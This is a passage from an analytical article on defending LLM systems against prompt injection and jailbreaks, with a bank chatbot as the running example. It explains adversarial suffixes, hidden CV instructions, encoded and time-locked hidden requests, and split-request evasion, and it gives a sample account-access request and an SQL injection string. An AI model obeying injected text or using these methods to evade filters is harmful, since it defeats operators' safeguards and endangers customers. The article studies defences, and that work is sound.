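# Validating natural-language input to AI systems: prompt fingerprinting, behavioural logging and intent modelling

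## What input validation does, and where it sits in an AI system

Input validation means checking that data meets a program's requirements before the program acts on it. The quantity field in a web shop, for example, should accept a whole number above zero and reject a word, a negative number or a fragment of code. Programmers can do this well when they know what form the input should take.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chat assistants, takes ordinary sentences as input, and these have no fixed format to check. A user whose request is refused can reword it and try again as often as they like. Firms that run these systems therefore put other checks around the model. Some look for statistical oddities in the text, some compare it with known bad prompts, some use a separate model to judge the user's intent, and some review logs of past behaviour. How well each check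 works depends largely on whether it still catches a request after the user rewords it.

### Checking input in ordinary software

MITRE's *CWE-20*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses "validation" strictly, to mean checking whether an input is already safe without altering it. Many programmers also use the word for filtering, which removes dangerous parts, and for escaping, which marks special characters so that the next program does not misinterpret them. The strict sense is more useful here because a check that only accepts or refuses can make just two kinds of error, accepting unsafe input and refusing safe input, and a tester can count both.

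A programmer can write such a check as an allow-list or a deny-list. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, gives the example of a number that should lie between 0 and 10. The allow-list accepts values in that range and refuses everything else, while the deny-list refuses values below 0 or above 10 and accepts everything else. The two give the same result for numbers but not for words. In JavaScript, the language of MDN's example, any comparison between an ordinary word and a number is false, so the allow-list refuses the word and the deny-list accepts it. MDN prefers allow-lists because a deny-list can let through input that its programmer didn't anticipate, and MITRE tells programmers to accept only input that they know to be good. MITRE still finds deny-lists useful for detecting likely attacks and rejecting plainly malformed input, but not as the only defence.

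Most allow-lists test type, length and range, but input can pass all these tests and still be wrong. In MITRE's example of a shop with a fixed price of 20, the code accepts any whole number as the quantity, so a customer who orders minus three items receives a credit of 60. In another MITRE example, the word "boat" is entered in a colour field. It contains only letters, as it should, but it isn't a colour. MDN calls the test of format "syntactic validation" and the test of content "semantic validation". Semantic validation in this sense only checks that a value falls within a range or appears on a list, so the program doesn't have to understand the input.

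Before any of these tests, the program should convert equivalent spellings to one form, a step programmers call canonicalisation or normalisation. *IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them*, a coding rule from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, shows what goes wrong when the tests come first. A program searches its input for angle brackets, the characters that open and close a web page's code. An attacker uses rare variants of those brackets, so the search finds nothing and the program accepts the text. The program then converts the variants into ordinary brackets, which puts the forbidden code inside the system. If the program converts the text before searching it, the same search catches the brackets. The method relies on a published standard that lists which characters count as equivalent.

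Valid input can still be dangerous. MITRE's example is the surname O'Reilly, which a validation check should accept, although its apostrophe can end a piece of text early in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Deleting the apostrophe records the wrong name. Escaping it keeps the name intact and marks the apostrophe as an ordinary character. A parameterised query sends the command and the name to the database separately, so the database never treats the name as a command, whatever it contains. Neither remedy works on a language model, because the model does not separate commands from data, as David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025.

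### The path of a request

Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant for its customers, and one of its rules forbids the assistant from helping anyone get into another person's account. A customer types Request A: "How can I get into my sister's bank account without her knowing?"

The software around the model first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. It combines the bank's instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, any relevant documents and the customer's sentence. Tags usually mark where each part came from. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of these systems, describes a scheme with separate tags for text from the system, the model and the user.

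Next, the bank has to decide which text the input check should cover. For ordinary software, MITRE advises validating input after the program has combined its sources, because pieces that pass separately can break a rule together. The same applies when a customer spreads a question over three messages. But the assembled prompt also contains the bank's own rule about entering other people's accounts, which a crude word filter would flag every time. A bank may well want one check on the customer's words alone and another on the conversation.

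If the request passes, the model produces an answer, which may be a refusal, because developers train models to decline some requests. A further check can then examine the answer before the customer sees it. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* (March 2026 version) tells those who build such systems to examine and sanitise every response before returning it. Checking the answer is useful because the customer controls the wording of the question but has much less control over the wording of the reply. Instructions for getting into an account, for example, look much the same however the customer asked for them. But if the assistant can also act, by moving money or changing a password, a check on the final text may come too late to prevent harm.

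Finally, the system logs the exchange so that staff can look for patterns later. *Input threats*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, suggests recording the input, any alarms it set off, the model version, the output, and anything a filter blocked.

### Authority and permission

A check along this path can test whether a text has the authority to instruct the system or whether a user's request is permitted.

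Prompt injection raises the question of authority, because the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction from its operator or user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score job applications. One candidate, who has no access to the system and no authority to instruct it, hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model follows the instruction.

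The question of permission arises with jailbreaks, which are prompts a user uses to get a model to give what its rules forbid. More broadly, it arises with rewritten requests, which are worded differently from a forbidden request but ask for the same answer. The person typing Request A is allowed to talk to the bank's assistant and tell it what he wants, but he isn't allowed to have what he is asking for.

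Writers disagree about what "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" mean. Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it to mean jailbreaking. His definition, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, requires trusted and untrusted text to be joined. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also treats the two as distinct techniques, which an attacker can combine. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* counts any user prompt that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways as prompt injection, which includes most jailbreaks. *AI Insights* keeps the two apart but describes jailbreaking as an attempt to reach the model's internal workings, a description that hardly fits a customer who only types sentences.

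The distinction between authority and permission matters because different evidence settles each question. Authority depends on where the text came from, and a designer can often act on that without knowing what the text means. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. An assistant reading a stranger's email then cannot do anything the stranger could not do. No comparable rule helps with permission, which is the main concern here. Request A comes from a genuine customer through the proper channel, so all the evidence lies in what it means and what the customer intends to do with the answer.

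Request C is "How can I get into my sister's bank account without her noticing?" It differs from Request A by one word, and any human reader would treat the two alike. A deny-list containing the phrase "without her knowing" blocks Request A but not Request C. Normalising the text first does not help, because no standard treats "knowing" and "noticing" as spellings of the same word. Prompt fingerprints, which are compact representations of known prompts, are an attempt to catch such rewordings.

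Request B is "My sister is away: what steps would open her banking app for her?" It shares hardly any wording with Request A, and nothing in it suggests secrecy. The wording alone can't show whether this is Request A with the incriminating part left out or an innocent request from a brother whose sister is in hospital and has asked him to pay her rent. The bank's rule applies in both cases, so the assistant should not talk him through opening the app. It could reasonably explain how the sister can authorise someone to act for her, though the same reply to Request A would seem too accommodating.

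### Counting the errors

Tests of these checks often use three measures. The detection rate is the share of forbidden requests that a check flags. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable requests that it flags. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden answer.

The first two describe a single check, while the attack success rate usually describes the whole system. A request can pass the input check and still fail, because the model refuses or because the check on the answer stops it. The rate also depends heavily on how hard the attackers try, so it means little without a description of the attack. Willison's *Prompt injection* describes a test from October 2025 in which fourteen researchers attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but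 the rate rose above 90% for most of the twelve when attackers could try repeatedly and adjust to what they saw.

The other two measures depend on how the testers label request B, since they must label every test request as forbidden or acceptable before they can calculate a rate. If they label B forbidden, a check that lets it through has a lower detection rate. Stopping B counts as a false positive if they label it acceptable. Two teams could therefore run the same check on the same requests and publish different figures without either making a mistake.

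Even with the labels settled, a check with good detection and false positive rates can raise mostly false alarms if malicious requests are rare. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a check has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are correct, or just under 1%.

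The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of requests that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

With p at 1 in 10,000, the acceptable requests so outnumber the malicious ones that f governs the result:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
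|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Improving detection makes little difference by comparison. With a false positive rate of 1%, even a check that caught all 100 malicious requests would produce alarms that were correct only 1% of the time.

Axelsson worked through this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) for programs that watch computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He thought operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. His evidence came from power stations, paper mills and ships because nobody had tested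 this in computer security, but bank staff would probably be no more patient.

The figure of 100 in a million is an assumption, and the result depends on it. During a wave of fraud in which 1 request in 100 is malicious, nearly half the alarms from the same check, with 1% false positives, would be correct. On an ordinary day, an alarm is weak evidence against the customer who set it off. It might justify a clarifying question or a second, slower check, but not locking the account, because the bank would lock out about 110 innocent customers for every guilty one.

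## Why sanitising does not carry over from code to language

### How a name becomes a command

Suppose the bank also has an ordinary web page where staff look up a customer's balance by name. The program behind the page builds its database query by joining a fixed opening to whatever the clerk types. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* uses nearly the same query as its example of what to avoid. If the clerk types "tom", the database receives this:

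```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'
```

An attacker types `tom' or '1'='1` instead. His first apostrophe closes the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

One always equals one, so the condition holds for every row and the database returns every customer's balance.

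*Command injection attacks, continuations, and the Lambek calculus* (Thielecke, 2016) explains this kind of attack with a parse tree, the branching diagram a program builds to group the parts of a command. The programmer expects the typed name to be a leaf at the end of the branch that compares it with `user_name`. The injected "or" sits higher in the tree and makes that comparison one of two alternatives, the other always true. The resulting query is valid SQL, so a check for malformed commands would pass it.

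A parameterised query uses a question mark as a placeholder for the customer's name. The database builds the query's parse tree before it receives the name, so the name can only be a leaf in that tree. If the input is `tom' or '1'='1`, the database searches for a customer with exactly that name and finds no match.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model has no equivalent step. Software cuts the assembled prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. David C's argument that prompt injection differs from SQL injection starts here. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in a query, whereas in a model both are tokens that influence the prediction. The tags a bank puts around its customer's text are tokens too. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, a 2026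 paper on the templates programmers use to assemble prompts, describes the result as a single flat stream in which the model must infer which parts carry authority.

Models often infer correctly which text is instruction and which is data. David C accepts that marking outside text as data makes an attack harder, and researchers keep looking for ways to train models to make the distinction. *SoK* (2026), a paper on the range of prompt injection attacks, cites several attempts, including StruQ, SecAlign and the "instruction hierarchy". David C objects that all such methods impose the distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. They can reduce the number of successful attacks, but nobody can guarantee that the model will keep data separate from instructions, as a parameterised query does.

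Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and uses the same list wherever the token came from. The word "help" in the bank's instructions and the word "help" in a customer's message therefore start out identical. Now suppose some part of the model has to tell from such numbers whether they came from trusted or untrusted text, and that the two are equally common. The lowest error rate it could achieve is

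error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, for example, even the best possible judge is wrong 1% of the time.

The overlap is certain in the initial embeddings, but a model doesn't decide anything from those alone. In its later layers, the numbers for each token also reflect the token's position and surroundings, and Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains there. The assumption is reasonable, but their result depends heavily on it. The result is a reason not to expect a guarantee from this architecture, but it doesn't estimate how often a well-trained model will be fooled. It also doesn't cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or that leave decisions about tools to a program outside the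 model.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. If a bank's AI assistant can transfer money and also reads incoming email, anyone who can email it has some chance of getting it to transfer money. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that they can fix a language model. He advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use, and then to limit those tools with deterministic code, which applies the same rule every time. For example, a payment program can refuse any transfer above £50 to a new payee, however persuasive the email was. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job if a firm can't tolerate the remaining risk.

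### What each method relies on

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) treats input validation as a question about formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that a grammar defines exactly, and valid input is input that belongs to the set. According to the paper, the widely used database engines PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL all have grammars of a type that lets a program always decide whether a string belongs to the language. English has no complete grammar of this kind, and one wouldn't help the bank much, because Request A is a correct English sentence. The conventional methods all rely in some way on the exactness of formal languages, and each loses that exactness in a slightly different way when applied to English.

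A deny-list has some chance against SQL injection because the attacker needs particular characters. In the example above, he can't get out of the name field without an apostrophe, and a program can search for apostrophes. But an attacker can make a forbidden request in English without using any particular word, as in Request B. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. Those phrases also appear in innocent messages. "Someone used my sister's card without her knowing, what should she do?" contains the words that a deny-list would take from Request A, but a bank wants to receive messages like this.

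An allow-list needs a rule that describes everything acceptable and that a program can apply, such as "a whole number above zero". The acceptable questions a bank's customers might ask have no form in common, only the fact that answering them does no harm. Free text was already difficult before language models. ipsec.pl's *Input validation of free form Unicode text in Python* quotes OWASP guidance that free-text fields, such as blog entries, are the hardest to validate. Ordinary software could tolerate this because a server stores and displays a blog entry without acting on what it means, whereas an AI assistant acts on the meaning of a message.

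Escaping works only if the list of special characters is short and the receiving program always applies the escaping rules. Even for databases, OWASP strongly discourages relying on it, partly because the details differ from one database to another. In English, any word can be part of an instruction, and no mark reliably makes a model treat an instruction as quoted text. Quotation marks do this for human readers, and a model has usually learned the convention, but there is no guarantee that it will follow it. The bank can still strip copies of its own tags out of a customer's message so that the customer can't forge a message from the bank. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

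Canonicalisation needs a standard for deciding which inputs are equivalent, and no such standard exists for sentences. People would agree on whether Requests A and C are equivalent, but whether A and B are depends on what the brother intends. Small changes in meaning can also add up. Twenty rewordings, each of which seems to preserve the sense, could lead from Request A to a harmless question about how joint accounts work. There is no obvious point at which a program should stop treating the sentences as equivalent, and no standard form to convert them to.

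Parameterisation works because the database finishes interpreting the command before the data arrives, whereas a model interprets commands and data together. The customer's own message poses a further difficulty because it has to affect what the assistant does. If the bank could put that message in a slot where the model never treated it as a request, the assistant would be very secure but unable to answer the customer.

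### What ordinary validation still does

Several of the old checks are still worth running because they test a message's form and don't depend on its meaning. A length limit keeps costs down and leaves less room to hide instructions in long text, but it won't stop Request A, which has twelve words.

Unicode normalisation is as useful for a model's input as for a database's. But NFKC, the form SEI describes as often the most suitable for validation, does not merge identical-looking letters from different alphabets, so a bank that wants to catch them needs a separate table of look-alikes.

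The software should also decode text in standard encodings, such as base64, before checking it. OpenSSF's *Canonicalize Input Before Validating* warns that unexpected changes of encoding can let an attacker get around validation. Sassaman and colleagues argue more generally that programs which exchange messages must interpret them identically, and that attackers exploit any differences. This applies to a filter and a model, because if the model can decode a message that the filter can't, the filter has in effect checked a different message. Decoding the standard formats solves part of this problem, but a user can also make up a code and explain it to the model.

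The strongest of the surviving methods is to stop accepting free language. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes "prompt templates", a fixed collection of approved sentences with blanks. One example is a request for an email assistant to schedule a meeting, with blanks for the attendees and date. A classifier picks the template closest to what the user typed, and only that template reaches the model. The provider can check every template in advance. If the model's output is also deterministic, the provider could replace the model with a table of stored answers, which shows how much usefulness this method gives up.

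*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) applies a similar idea to messages that an assistant receives from outside agents. A language model converts each message into a structured format with a closed vocabulary and typed values, and an ordinary program verifies the result. An attacker may manipulate the converting model, but the verifier still rejects any field that the format doesn't allow. A model learns the format from examples of harmless conversations, so nobody has to write it by hand. *CBCL* (2026) takes this approach further by proposing a restricted language for communication between agents.

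Instead of accepting free text, a bank could offer a menu with entries for checking a balance, reporting a lost card and authorising someone to act for you. The man who wanted to type Request A would find no entry for it, but he would find the one for authorising someone, which is the right answer to the innocent version of Request B. However, customers use a chat assistant largely for questions that don't fit the menu, and the bank would still have to accept sentences for those.

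### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The nearest thing to a parameterised query for language models is a design in which untrusted text can't influence what the system does next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs for agents, which are systems where a model can act through tools such as email or a calendar. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

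The simplest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. A customer service agent might fetch a link to the customer's last order or send them to the password-change page. Documents cannot inject instructions because the model never reads them.

A more flexible design has the model commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. Asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, the model plans to read the calendar and then email the boss at a given address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the address, because the model settled both before opening the calendar, but it can still change what the email says.

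The likeness to SQL begins to fail once the data arrives. In both cases the command is already complete, but a database only compares the name it receives with other names. A model has to read the calendar and write about it, so an instruction hidden there can affect what it writes.

In Willison's "dual LLM" design, only a second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text. The first model has tools but never receives that text. If it needs an email address from a document, it has the second model find one and store it under a label. The first model can then issue a command such as "send the message to the address under this label" without receiving the address. Ordinary software fills in the address when the message goes out. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, take this further. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the system, the model writes a complete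 program that calls the tools and hands untrusted text to models without privileges. David C calls the work by Debenedetti and colleagues one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection by design.

The second model can still be wrong or deceived, so the designer should ask it for as little as possible. To collect a month's invoices, for example, an agent can have a separate model look at each file and answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file will then be mistaken for an invoice.

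All these designs make the agent less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so each of their designs restricts what the agent may attempt.

The designs determine whose text has the authority to direct the system, and the man who types Request A already has that authority. They protect the user's own request from interference, so a planning agent would make a plan for Request A. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the planning design doesn't stop injections in the user's own prompt. Their partial remedy is to discard the prompt once it has served its purpose. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give him a large discount, the system turns the request into a database search, deletes the message, and only then writes the reply. This works because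 the dealer already knows that a proper reply contains the current offers, whereas a bank can't list the proper replies to every question about accounts.

The same gap exists in SQL. OWASP points out that an attacker can skip injection and replace one legal value with another that the application is allowed to look up but the attacker is not. A parameterised query for the sister's name prevents injection but still returns the sister's balance. The usual remedy is access control, in which a program checks whether the logged-in user has a right to that account.

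Access control also helps with language models, and it handles part of Request A. If the assistant can only act on the logged-in customer's accounts, no wording will make it open the sister's. But the brother asked how *he* could get in, and the assistant can answer that without using any tools. It could explain what the bank's telephone staff ask, or where people tend to write down their codes. If he then logs in with his sister's details, access control will not stop him, because the bank's software will treat him as his sister. To refuse to give this advice, some part of the system has to judge what the request means.

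### What the impossibility proofs prove

Two groups of researchers have proved theorems about the limits of such judgement. Both groups use the word "impossible", but their theorems depend on assumptions that a bank's filter may not meet.

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish syntactic censorship, which tests whether a string contains or matches something, from semantic censorship, which tests what it means. Their first argument concerns requests or answers that contain computer programs, and it uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it behaves that way. Some programs behave like viruses and others don't, so no filter can correctly sort all programs into viruses and harmless software.

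The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It is also about programs, and Request A doesn't contain one. Even for programs, it rules out only a procedure that is right about every one. Antivirus software has worked under the same limit for decades, missing some viruses but catching many.

Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem does cover messages of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code to its answer when a user asks, and that the user can decode the result. It also assumes that if a text is forbidden, so is any coded version that the user can decode. Under these assumptions, a filter that examines only the answer must permit everything or forbid everything.

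To prove this, suppose the filter permits "The branch opens at nine" and forbids an explanation of how to get past the bank's telephone checks. A user could have arranged with the model that the sentence about opening hours stands for the forbidden explanation. By the principle, the filter should then forbid that sentence too. A user could make the same arrangement for any permitted sentence, so either all sentences are permissible or none are.

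A filter that also reads the prompt has a better chance of catching coded output, because the user normally has to explain the code to the model in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result doesn't apply to methods that combine both sources, although they expect such methods to run into the other difficulties. The arrangement in the example is also useless in practice, since a user who could write it already has the forbidden explanation. A realistic attacker would need encryption or some other code that works on text he hasn't seen. Encrypted text looks like gibberish, which a bank can block without losing anything.

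The principle is stricter than anything a bank would adopt, because it forbids any sentence that somebody might have given a secret meaning. A practical filter would block sentences based on how likely a secret meaning is, and a sentence about opening hours hardly ever has one.

Glukhov and colleagues also make a stronger argument. A user can request harmless pieces of a harmful answer in separate conversations and then combine them. No check on a single message can detect this. However, the user must know which pieces to request and how they fit together, which is sometimes the hard part.

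*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there can be a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The filter may query the model during training but can't inspect the model's internal workings when in use.

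In the proof, an attacker hides a forbidden request inside innocent text. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words when it writes ordinary questions. The attacker replaces those numbers with the encrypted request. Well-encrypted data looks random, so the resulting questions look like any others. The target model recovers the numbers from the words, decrypts them and answers the request.

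A time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set and slow to solve, keeps the filter from doing the same. Its solution is the key to the encrypted request. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver takes a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret prime numbers.

If r is 2, t is 10 and n is 77, someone who doesn't know the factors of 77 has to start from 2 and square ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The setter knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut based on (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), which is 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. The setter therefore only has to calculate 2⁴, which is 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find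 the factors, and the setter can choose t so that the model has time to finish the squarings but the filter doesn't.

Two further theorems remove the limit on the filter's speed and cover any filter that runs in a feasible amount of time. But they require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key that the attacker can use to encrypt. Ball and colleagues also prove versions for filters that check answers, where even a filter slower than the model fails, and for filters that rewrite prompts before passing them on.

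All these results rest on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. More importantly, they show only that such a model can exist. The model in the proof is built to recover and follow hidden messages, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have a history of becoming real, and cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had once looked like a theoretical curiosity. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the proof, but it doesn't make this attack likely against a model that nobody built to follow hidden messages.

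Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee its safety. That conclusion is most worrying, and hard to dispute, for a bank that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust and relies on a cheap filter to keep the model safe. The bank can reduce the risk, at a higher cost, by using a check about as capable as the model or one that examines the model's internal workings.

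None of the theorems gives a detection rate. They are all consistent with a filter that stops 95 out of 100 ordinary attempts to get into someone else's account, and with one that stops only five. The man who wants his sister's money is also unlikely to encrypt anything. He will probably try Request A and, when refused, try something like Request B.

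## Statistical filters and altered prompts

In 2023 and 2024 several groups tried to clean up prompts, or at least spot abnormal ones, without having to understand them. They were mostly defending against GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a program published by Zou and colleagues in 2023. GCG adds a suffix, often about 20 tokens long, to a plainly worded forbidden request and keeps swapping tokens in the suffix until the model answers. Robey, Wong and colleagues estimated in *SmoothLLM* (2023) that finding one suffix takes about 256,000 queries, though an attacker can often reuse it on other requests and other models.

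This search does not favour readable text, so the suffix is usually a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. It also tends to stop working when a few of its characters change. Perplexity filters check for the jumble, while the other methods change or delete parts of the prompt to try to disable the suffix.

### Perplexity filtering

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The filter runs the prompt through a model, which gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of t tokens,

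perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Suppose a prompt has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01, whose product is 0.0001. The formula amounts to dividing 1 by that product and taking the fourth root, which gives a perplexity of 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If the last token had a probability of 0.000001, the perplexity would be 100. The filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold, on the assumption that attacks are harder to predict than ordinary messages.

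Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small older model, to measure the perplexity of prompts. Nearly 90% of their GCG attack prompts scored above 1,000, and the best single threshold was 997. But some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts they collected scored ten times higher than the attacks. Like many messages from a bank's customers, these were often single words or short phrases, and they tended to contain code, mathematics, misspellings or non-English text.

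A perplexity filter can flag a sentence because of one typing mistake. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2's perplexity as 136.60 for "This film is good" and 1,044.97 for "This film is goodd", which is over the threshold. "This film is bad" scores 237.38, although it means the opposite of the first sentence.

Alon and Kamfonas reduced false alarms by training a classifier on both perplexity and length, because GCG prompts are long and most ordinary prompts with high perplexity are short. In their test, it caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

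Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, also tried measuring perplexity in windows of ten tokens, so that a long readable request couldn't hide a short unreadable suffix. Both versions of their filter caught nearly every GCG prompt, but they also flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions on average. At 6%, a bank with a million ordinary requests would get about 60,000 false alarms. Jain and colleagues considered refusing so many users untenable and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences.

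The filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a standard list of plainly worded harmful requests, so it passes every request on that list as long as nobody adds a suffix. It would presumably pass Request A too.

An attacker who knows about the filter can make the program search for a suffix that is both readable and effective. When Jain and colleagues tried this, the two aims conflicted. Ten-token suffixes did best, with an attack success rate of 52%, but only 32% of them passed the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues left open whether better search programs would change this result.

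Perplexity filters work less well against some later attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined BEAST, an attack that raised the highest perplexity in only 2 of 21 examples. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against readable ones. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes looking for a lasting shift in how predictable the text is. This method doesn't need any single stretch to look like gibberish, so it may catch a more fluent suffix, but Request A has no suffix.

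### SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues' SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy. A separate judging program labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns a random answer from the majority group, or from the safe answers if there is a tie.

The method assumes that the attack is fragile. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. In their Llama 2 tests, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 5, the attack will fail on nearly every altered copy.

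If α is the chance that the attack fails on one copy, and N is the number of copies, the chance that the vote stops it is

Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and an α of 0.8, the vote stops the attack 99.4% of the time. With an α of 0.1, it stops the attack only 0.2% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Voting makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely, so the guarantee depends on the assumption that small edits break the attack.

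GCG largely met that assumption. Without a defence, it succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two models that anyone can download. With more than six copies and random character swaps, both rates fell below 1%. The defence also halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes readable prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4. However, the model must generate N answers for every message, and the defence causes some loss of quality. On one test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and only 5% of characters changed.

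Request A has 64 characters, so changing 10% alters six of them. One copy might read "How cmn I get inio my sistbr's bank accoynt withou3 her kn0wing?" People and most models can still read this, so the vote gives the answer the model would probably have given to the original request.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that flags prompts without altering them. The program makes shortened copies of the prompt by deleting the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. It gives the original and all the copies to a safety filter, a separate model that labels text as safe or harmful. If the filter labels any version harmful, the program flags the prompt.

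This procedure guarantees that the program detects harmful prompts with suffixes of up to d tokens at least as often as the filter detects the same prompts without suffixes. Suppose the filter recognises Request A as harmful, and an attacker adds a suffix of 15 tokens. If d is 20, one of the shortened versions is exactly Request A, so the program must flag the prompt, whatever the suffix says and however the attacker found it.

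That is why Kumar and colleagues could report "certified" detection rates of 92% and 100% without running an attack. They measured how accurately two filters, one built on Llama 2 (92%) and one on the smaller model DistilBERT (100%), classified plainly worded AdvBench prompts. With suffix erasure, the filters also correctly labelled at least 97% and 98% of ordinary prompts, respectively.

In one experiment, an attack on the DistilBERT filter itself used 20-token suffixes to make it label every harmful prompt as safe. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions brought detection back above 90% and took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt, but this sampling gives up the formal guarantee.

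Attackers can add tokens anywhere in a prompt, not only at the end. To allow for this, the program has to try every combination of deletions. With DistilBERT this took 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two added tokens and 28 seconds for up to six.

A more basic limit is that the guarantee covers additions but not rewording. Deleting parts of Request B cannot produce Request A, because B does not contain A. Whether the program flags B therefore depends entirely on how the filter classifies it.

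### Repairing and rewriting the prompt

Changing characters at random damages ordinary messages as well as attacks. Two later methods try to disturb the attack while keeping the prompt readable.

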